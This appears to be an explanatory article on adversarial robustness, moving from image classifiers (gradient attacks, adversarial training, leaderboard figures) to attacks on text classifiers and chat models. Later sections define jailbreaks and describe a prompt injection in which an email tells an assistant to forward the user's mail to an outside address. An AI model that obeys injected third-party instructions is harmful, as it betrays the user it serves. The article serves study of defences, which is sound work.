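# Adversarial robustness of language models, and how it differs from robustness in image classifiers

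## What is adversarial robustness, and how was it defined for images?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model behaves as intended when someone chooses the input to make it fail. Researchers usually measure a model by its accuracy, which is the fraction of examples it gets right in a test set they have put aside. Accuracy predicts fairly well how the model will do on similar inputs, but the test examples were not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, so accuracy predicts little about how it will do against an opponent who can search for a single input that makes it fail. For example, a spam filter that judges 999 in 1,000 messages correctly offers no protection against a sender who has learned to write the kind of message it misses and sends only those.

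Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case as a formula. Take a model $f$, an input $x$ and a perturbation set $C(x)$, meaning the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The quantity of interest is the largest change in output that any of them produces:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

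$d_{\text{out}}$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and a small $\delta^*$ means the model is robust at $x$. Image classifiers assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. For these models, researchers could define $C(x)$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ in a line each and search for the maximum with calculus.

### From spam filters to images

The early attacks were on text. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed the MIT Spam Conference that one machine-learning spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a spam message to get it through. That same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described the weakness in linear filters generally. A linear filter gives every word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail, and adds up the weights. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds "good" words until the total drops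 below the threshold. The new message didn't have to look like the original, as long as it could still sell something.

Many researchers hoped that models more complicated than a weighted sum would resist attack. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated attacks on such models, including support vector machines and neural networks, using the model's gradients to decide how to alter the input. That same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks, which had just begun to dominate image recognition. Szegedy's team could compute a slight change to a picture that made the network mislabel it. Inputs chosen to make a model fail have since been called adversarial examples. Researchers still disagree about why they exist.

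*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness in image classifiers as a more clearly defined problem than later ones. The attacker tried to cause a misclassification, the rules limited the change to each pixel, and researchers measured robustness by accuracy on a test set.

### The norm-bounded threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. To state the one for images, treat a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker starts from an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and chooses a change $d$, subject to

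$$\|d\|_\infty=\max_i |d_i|\le\varepsilon ,\qquad x+d\in[0,1]^n ,$$

and wins if $f(x+d)\neq y$. The symbol $\|d\|_\infty$ stands for a norm, a mathematical measure of size; this one is simply the largest change to any single value. A common choice of the limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A change that respects such a limit is a norm-bounded perturbation. Other norms give other versions of the problem: the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares, lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

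In Schwinn and colleagues' formula, $C(x)$ is then the set of all valid images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the distance between outputs is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise.

Researchers usually assume the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights and any defence around it ("white-box" access). Schwinn and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks, so it gives the most accurate estimate of how good a defence is.

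The limit $\varepsilon$ needs more defending, since real attackers have no reason to observe it. Without some limit, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and a model that then answered "dog" would be right. The limit stands in for the condition that a person would still see the same thing in the picture. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. Nick Frosst, then at Google Brain, pointed out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down.

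### Why an invisible change can be a large one

A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose that it multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total score is above zero. Suppose too that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, so that no single value counts for much. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every value with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to every value with a negative one. All the contributions now push the same way, and the score moves by

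$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001\approx 4.7 ,$$

although no pixel has visibly changed. (Values already close to 0 or 1 cannot move the full distance, so on a real image the total would be a little lower.) If the score is a log-odds, as it is in logistic regression, a shift of 4.7 takes the classifier from 91% confidence that the picture shows a cat to 9%.

If a coin toss instead decides the direction in which each value moves, and the size of each change stays the same, most of the contributions cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.001, the score typically moves by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than under attack. Testing this classifier with random noise would therefore make it seem stable.

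Deep networks are not linear, so the sum does not by itself explain their failures. But it does show how changes can add up to a large effect, even under a tight limit on each pixel, when an attacker can change 150,528 values together.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker can see from a linear classifier's weights which way to push each pixel. For a deep network, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is a number that is high when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. During training, a program computes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker with white-box access does the same computation for the pixels and adjusts them to raise the loss.

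The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does so in one step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Each value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the optimal attack on the linear classifier above. On a deep network, the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to $x$, so the loss after a full-sized step can differ from the estimate based on the gradient.

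Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that differs from the original image by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points inside the perturbation set and keep the best result. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which *AdaGAT* (2025) places in the same line of work, instead makes the distance between the original and altered images part of what it optimises.

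Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly both before and after a given attack. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the documentation for a public leaderboard of robust models, gives an example using 50 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and a 2019 model trained to resist attack. The model labels 46 of the 50 correctly when there is no attack. It still labels 29 correctly under PGD at 8/255, and 26 under two stronger gradient attacks. Its robust accuracy is therefore 58% or 52%, depending on the attack.

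A measured robust accuracy is thus always an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might flip more images. For one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), accuracy at 8/255 was 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has become the standard test. Researchers usually can't compute the true worst case. Schwinn and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard in most practical settings, which means that no known method solves it efficiently as networks grow.

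A lower bound on robust accuracy comes from proving mathematically that no perturbation in the set changes the label. The RobustBench leaderboard includes one small network whose upper and lower bounds nearly meet. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### Adversarial training

If PGD finds the inputs on which a model fails, an obvious remedy is to train the model on them. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this idea the form that has lasted, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

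$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+d,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, which is to find the permitted change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the average loss low on the altered images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights to alter the images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the updated weights.

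Adversarial training is appealing because it directly minimizes the loss under the worst change the threat model permits. If PGD found this inner maximum exactly, a low training loss would mean that no permitted change does much harm on the training images. PGD only approximates the maximum, and running ten attack steps per batch makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

The one-step method is a tempting alternative, and it can work. But it can also produce a network that resists the one-step attack and no stronger one, a failure that ordinary testing does not reveal. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 against plain one-step attacks. With a limit of 2/255, the network classified 90.81% of unaltered images correctly, and 74.72% under AutoAttack. With a limit of 12/255, it still classified 80.23%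 of unaltered images correctly, but none under AutoAttack.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tests a safeguard against this collapse. A fast training method that had previously collapsed in about half of its runs did not collapse in any of four runs with the safeguard, and it reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Only multi-step training did better in the comparison, and it required several times as much computation. Four runs are not many, but the result suggests that fast training can now provide much of the robustness of multi-step training, at least for small networks.

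### Where the image problem stands

RobustBench is the usual place to look for the state of the art. Its maintainers test submitted models with AutoAttack and lower a model's score when someone finds a better attack on it. They accept only defences that are deterministic, have usable gradients and run no optimisation while classifying, because other defences often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

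The figures below for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, come from RobustBench's lists as of April 2026. Those for ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs in a thousand categories, come from Ecosyste.ms's copy of RobustBench as of March 2025.

| Test set and limit | Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
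| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top of leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of leaderboard | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training gives a lot of protection, whereas ordinary training gives none. Researchers have raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by almost 30 percentage points since Madry and colleagues' entry, partly with bigger networks and partly with more data. The leading model, from 2024, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. An attacker can still change this model's answer from right to wrong on about a fifth of all CIFAR-10 test images, even though the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, there are only ten possible labels, and researchers knew the limit on the attacker's changes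 in advance. No newer entry had overtaken the model by April 2026, perhaps because the methods have stalled or only because people have stopped submitting.

The ordinary model in the ImageNet rows is an older and smaller network than the top robust one, so its lower accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show that models can become robust without losing accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 leaderboard models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Roughly half of the pairings used related rather than identical designs. With identical designs only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two hardly change.

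A model that withstands the worst change of 8/255 can also do badly on more ordinary changes that its training objective does not cover, such as fog. The documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied includes a test on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, where a standard model scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Fog is an extreme case, and adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

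Even for images, where the problem is simpler to define, it remains open after more than a decade. Rando and colleagues call it a "toy" problem and consider it largely unsolved.

### What changes with a language model

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and returns one label. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers learned during training. Embeddings are continuous, like pixel values, and can be changed slightly. Tokens are discrete, with no token partway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker who can only type text cannot change a sentence by a small numerical amount such as 8/255.

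The output differs as much as the input. Given a text $x$, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and asks the model again, until the answer is complete. Schwinn and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ as a product over these steps:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

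A language model samples its output at random, so the same question can get different answers. An attack on it therefore shifts the probability distribution over possible texts, whereas an attack on a classifier changes one label.

It is also less clear what a language model should do than what object a picture shows. In its main training run, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, some of which its developer would not want it to imitate. Developers then give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests and follow the developer's rules. This training typically uses example answers and ratings of the model's output by people or other models. It makes some answers much less probable in the situations it covers, but no code in the model forbids them, so attackers look for situations that the training did not cover.

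A jailbreak is an input that a user enters to get a model to produce output its developer has prohibited. The user is the attacker and usually controls the entire conversation. Rando and colleagues define jailbreaks by the "harmful" content they produce, and put "harmful" in quotation marks because it has no formal definition.

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. Language models now often process web pages, documents or emails for a user, and they receive this material in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. A third party can place instructions in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the others to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the injection has succeeded. The user asked for nothing improper and is harmed, and the developer may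 well permit the assistant to forward email. The failure is that the model followed an instruction from the third party.

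## What counts as a small change to a text?

The limit $\varepsilon$ on changes to an image is meant to ensure that the image still shows the same thing and so keeps its correct label. Text has no such limit because, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out, two texts are indistinguishable only if they are identical. (NLP is natural language processing, and TextAttack is a software library for attacking models that process text.) The size of a change also reveals little about its effect on meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now approved" into "the drug is not approved", while changing "doctor" to "physician" takes eight single-character edits and preserves the meaning of most sentences.

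Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, replaced the single condition on images with four possible conditions on text. An altered text may have to keep the original's meaning, be grammatical, share most of the original's characters, or avoid making a reader suspect tampering. Their example is the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning, while changing "compare" to "compares" makes the line ungrammatical but keeps the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee" also keeps the meaning, but would make a reader who knows Shakespeare suspicious. Which conditions matter depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, whereas people who download a pirated PDF don't care that someone has altered it.

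### The parts of an attack

Most of this research concerns classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on such a model in four parts. The goal defines success, such as making the model give any wrong label. The transformation generates candidate changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints rule out candidates that alter the text too much, and the search method decides which of the remaining candidates to try. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. It rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence when "perfect" is changed to "spotless".

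The search matters because the candidates multiply so fast. Suppose that a sentence has 20 words and the attacker has 10 substitutes for each. Counting the original word, every position has 11 options, which makes

$$11^{20}\approx 6.7\times 10^{20}$$

versions of the sentence. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 21 million years. Gradients can help to rank the candidates.

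A crude search is often enough in practice. A greedy search estimates how much each word matters to the classifier's answer, then replaces words one at a time, starting with the most important, until the answer changes. Morris and colleagues found that, under fairly loose constraints, a greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of short film reviews and needed 77 queries to the classifier on average. A more thorough search succeeded on 95.0% but needed 3,226 queries.

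Researchers report the outcome of an attack as either its success rate or the classifier's accuracy under attack, and the two numbers can look very different. TextAttack's documentation gives the results of running DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before any attack, leaving 157 to attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still labelled the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy on all 200 reviews fell from 78.5% to 14.5%.

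### Counting edits

The nearest thing to $\varepsilon$ for text is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use it to define robustness much as researchers do for images. A classifier $f$ is $k$-robust at a sentence $S$ if

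$$f(S')=f(S)\quad\text{for every } S' \text{ with } d_{\text{lev}}(S,S')\le k .$$

This perturbation set is precisely defined, and one can estimate its size. A sentence of 100 characters has 201 places for an edit: the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. At each place, the attacker can put any of 26 letters, a space or nothing, which makes 28 options. That gives at most 5,628 sentences one edit away, and at most about 32 million within two edits.

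But edit distance measures changes in spelling, while the correct label depends on meaning. The set for $k=1$ includes the change from "now" to "not", so a classifier that gave the two drug sentences different labels would fail the definition of robustness even if both labels were correct. The set does not include the change from "doctor" to "physician" until $k$ reaches 8, when it also includes a vast amount of nonsense.

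Character attacks had also gone out of favour, because a spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier seemed to stop them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed that this success depended on the rules researchers had set for the attacker. The attacker could not alter the first or last letter of a word, change a word of fewer than four letters, change the same word twice, or use anything but lowercase English letters. Their attack, Charmer, tests every position in the text, keeps the 20 that affect the classifier most, tries every character at each, makes the most damaging edit, and then repeats the process.

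Charmer succeeded on 0.96% of inputs under all five rules against one defence, which gives words with similar spellings the same internal code. When the researchers dropped only the rule about lowercase letters, it succeeded on 98.09%. A real spammer would have no reason to follow any of the rules, and without them Charmer succeeded every time, after an average of 1.47 edits against an undefended classifier and with similar ease against the defended ones.

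Training a classifier on Charmer's edits cut the success of one-character attacks from 64% to 20%, but an attack that swaps whole words succeeded 95% of the time, as before. A classifier can therefore become fairly robust to one kind of small change without becoming any more robust to another.

### Swapping words

A word-substitution attack may change the spelling freely but is supposed to preserve the meaning. The attacker needs a list of acceptable substitutes for each word, which could come from a thesaurus. PWWS, a 2019 attack, uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) instead uses HowNet, which describes words by smaller units of meaning.

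But a fixed list ignores context. "Great" can mean "excellent" or "very large", and one attack that Morris and colleagues examined turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". A list of single words also leaves out every paraphrase that changes the order or structure of a sentence, so none of the $6.7\times10^{20}$ versions counted above turns an active sentence into a passive one.

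Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built their lists of replacement words from embeddings. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, so a word's nearest neighbours are candidates to replace it. But people also use opposites in similar ways, such as "good" and "bad" to describe a film. The researchers therefore used counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A separate language model then removed candidates that didn't fit the surrounding words.

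The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 60 altered copies of a text and scores each by the probability the classifier gives the wrong label. It then mixes words from pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, changes another word in each new copy, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, which is called black-box access.

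The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. The classifier had 90% accuracy on unaltered reviews. In one review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes, and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive. The attack also succeeded on 70% of inputs to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Those sentences averaged only nine words, so the attack had fewer words to change.

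*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced another attack, TextFooler, which combines the adjusted word embeddings with the greedy search described above. BERT is a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapted into classifiers. In 2020 several groups began using BERT itself to generate substitutes, by hiding a word and having the model fill in the blank. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that success rates were above 90% on every model and dataset tested, but that some of the substitutes were not synonyms.

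### Did the altered texts keep their meaning?

By 2020, reported success rates were so high that the constraints needed checking. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered reviews kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's reviews averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those from Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found that half of TextFooler's reviews had more errors than the originals.

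Any search of this kind tends to find the gaps in its own constraints, because it stops when the classifier's output changes, and the output is more likely to change when the meaning really has changed. A classifier that labels the altered review negative is arguably correct.

One remedy was to tighten the constraints. TextFooler compared word embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It accepted a substitute word if the similarity was at least 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees or less. Guided by people's judgements, Morris and colleagues raised this minimum to 0.9, or about 26 degrees. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between embeddings of the whole sentence before and after the substitution, and rejected any substitute that introduced a grammatical error.

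The altered reviews now scored about 4 ("agree") for keeping their meaning. But the attack's success rate on the five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop; without it, the rate rose to 53–87%. Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that truly preserve meaning and grammar.

TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, but this was because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. With identical constraints, the genetic algorithm did slightly better.

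Their conclusion about robustness is harder to accept in full. Sentence embeddings are an imperfect guide to meaning. The scores that TextFooler used had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test. A cutoff strict enough to exclude nearly every bad substitute will probably exclude many good ones too, so a success rate of 5% to 15% may understate how often a harmless change would fool the classifier. Some of the changes that met the strict constraints were also very slight. In one review, changing "film" to "films" changed the classifier's answer.

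Boxin Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with the quality of altered texts in 2021, when they used 14 kinds of attack to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered inputs for several standard language tasks. They found that around 90% of the results either changed the meaning or misled human readers as well, and they used people to filter them.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest check, with 378 participants and nine word-substitution attacks. Participants saw original and altered reviews in random order, labelled each one positive or negative, then said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The table also lists where each attack gets its substitutes.

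| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correct label from people | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model fills a blank | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model fills a blank | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model fills a blank | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA (a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack) | Adjusted embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
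| TextFooler | Adjusted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Adjusted embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | Adjusted embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| None (original reviews) | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Overall, people gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered reviews, compared with 11% of the originals. For all four attacks that use adjusted embeddings, people labelled the altered reviews about as well as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. For BAE and CLARE, they did little better than chance. This makes sense because these attacks use a language model to fill blanks with words that fit the context, and both "delicious" and "awful" fit in "the food was ___".

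TextFooler therefore looks much better here than it did in Morris and colleagues' study, but the two groups asked different questions. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative. Most of TextFooler's successes are real failures of the classifier if the text only has to keep its correct label, but many don't count if it also has to pass as normal writing, since participants suspected 61.5% of its reviews.

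Dyrmishi and colleagues also used the survey to test whether the share of words changed is a useful measure of how small a change is. Reviews with more altered words looked more suspicious and were harder to understand, but people were no less likely to label them correctly, at least for reviews of up to 50 words with up to 40% of them altered. For images, a tighter $\varepsilon$ makes it more certain that the label still holds, but the survey showed no such relationship for the share of words changed.

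### Adding a sentence instead

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem of paraphrase by leaving the original text unchanged and adding a sentence to the end. Their test used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which the answer to each question is a phrase in the paragraph. The added sentence had to resemble the question without answering it.

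One of the questions was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program changed the question's meaning by replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of the right type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attacker tried each remaining sentence on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

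Jia and Liang's program found "NBC" by searching for the word whose embedding was nearest to that of "ABC". They used closeness between embeddings to ensure that a sentence's meaning changed, whereas a year later Alzantot and colleagues used it, with adjusted embeddings, to keep the meaning the same.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models and scored their answers by F1, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the attacker could instead add any ten words, grammatical or not, the average for four of the models fell to 6.7.

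People's scores on the same task also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the attacker picked the worst of up to five versions, and people make occasional mistakes on any of them. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the four models scored between 39.0 and 46.9. In 96.6% of the models' errors, the answer came from the added sentence.

According to Jia and Liang, an image classifier that fails under attack is too sensitive, because it treats two pictures that mean the same thing as different. The reading models were instead too stable, since they treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. A definition of robustness that only requires a model's answer to stay the same under small edits would miss this weakness and could even reward it, since a model that ignored the difference between "now" and "not" would meet the definition.

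Adding a sentence is not a small change by character count. The added sentence can also actually answer the question, though Jia and Liang found this in only one of the 100 cases they checked. Another limitation is that the attack adds text in only one place. When they retrained a model on automatically generated sentences of this kind, its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it was only 39.2 when they put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few familiar names as answers.

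*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that training on small changes to the embeddings improved models' ordinary scores but did not defend them against Jia and Liang's sentences.

### From classifiers to chat models

These experiments showed that a text classifier can score 90% on a standard test and still be made to get most of those answers wrong by an attacker who sees only its outputs. The same is true of a chat model used as a classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues told Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, to classify texts and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels. With about two edits on average, a faster version of Charmer changed the model's answer on 93.5% to 97.1% of the inputs it had classified correctly, depending on the task. Safety training evidently did not help. But Llama 2 is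 several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to how chat models of 2026 handle misspelt text.

Researchers still use the attacks of 2018 to 2020 as a standard test for dedicated classifiers. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, try to detect altered texts rather than make the classifier withstand them. They hide important words one at a time and measure how far the text's embedding moves. The embedding of an altered text moves nearly twice as far on average. Their best detector was right 75.5% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the dataset, classifier and attack. But when a detector trained on misspellings was tested on BERT-Attack's word swaps, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.943 to 0.649.

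The definitions are harder to apply to a chat model's ordinary work. A word-substitution attack starts with a text whose correct label is known, and its constraints are meant to keep that label correct after the change. TextAttack's documentation distinguishes such altered texts from adversarial examples in general, which also include inputs that an attacker writes from scratch. Jailbreaks often belong in this wider group, because a user who wants a chat model to break its developer's rules need not start from a harmless request and stay within a few edits of it. The user can write a prompt of any length and change the subject halfway through.

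The requirement that text look natural also mostly doesn't apply to jailbreaks. Dyrmishi and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that fake news, spam and phishing have to convince a human reader after they get past the filter. A jailbreak only has to work on the model, so it doesn't matter if a person would find it absurd.

Prompt injection is more like Jia and Liang's experiment, since it also adds text to what the model reads. But their added sentence was only a distraction, and the paragraph still contained one correct answer that a program could check. A user's email has many acceptable summaries, so there is no single correct answer to check a model's summary against.

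## What counts as a failure when the answer is open-ended?

Most requests to a chat model have no single correct answer, so researchers who attack chat models can't define failure as a wrong label. They use a different definition, which also removes the limit on what the attacker may do.

### Two definitions

For image classifiers, whether a label counts as a failure depends on the original image. "Dog" is wrong, for example, if the attacker started from a picture of a cat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which the attacker succeeds if a change within the limit $\varepsilon$ makes the model's label wrong.

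For chat models, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, define failure by the output alone. Let $\text{Gen}(X)$ be the text that a model generates from an input $X$, and let $\text{isToxic}$ be a test that returns "true" for text the model should never produce. The input is a successful attack if

$$\Pr[\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X))]>\tau$$

for some chosen threshold $\tau$. The definition uses a probability because a chat model samples its answers. The choice of threshold matters, since an attacker can try again: a prompt that produces forbidden text 1% of the time will do so at least once in 100 tries with a probability of 63%.

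Unlike the definition for images, this formula contains no original input and no distance. $X$ can be any text, of any length.

### Why the limit disappears

Changes to an image are limited so that its original label stays correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no meaningful equivalent. (They presented this version of their 2025 paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, under a blunter title.) If a chat model should never produce a certain text, an attacker may use any input. In the worst-case formula at the start of the discussion of images, the perturbation set $C(x)$ then becomes the set of all texts for every $x$.

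Attackers of chat models may even alter the model. An attacker who could retrain an image classifier would succeed trivially by training it to give wrong labels. Altering a chat model is a more interesting test, because the attacker wants particular information from it and doesn't mind if its other abilities suffer.

The old definition also let researchers check the attack. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so with a limit of $\varepsilon=1$ the attacker can turn any picture into any other and must always succeed. Even with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives them all the same label, which is right for only a tenth of them. If an attack's success rate stays low however large the limit, someone has made a mistake in running the attack.

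*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies this check to AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers. In the published plots for the defence, attacks sometimes became less successful as the permitted change grew, which should not happen if the attacks work properly. A better attack, with the change limited to 0.25, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

A chat model has no equivalent check, because the attacker can already use any text and there is no larger limit to try. Even an unlimited attacker may fail, since a program that answers "I can't help with that" to everything will never produce forbidden text. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. As a partial substitute, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built test cases in which brute-force search had shown that a successful input existed. The best text attacks at the time failed to find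 these inputs, so their low success rates on safety-trained models were very weak evidence that the models were robust.

A definition of failure can also be too easy to meet. Rando and colleagues give the example of an attacker who types in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which counts as a failure even though the attacker learns nothing.

### Which rules do real attackers face?

Some researchers doubted the limit on how much an attacker may change an image before chat models became common. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) classified attackers by what they may submit to a model and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

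| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
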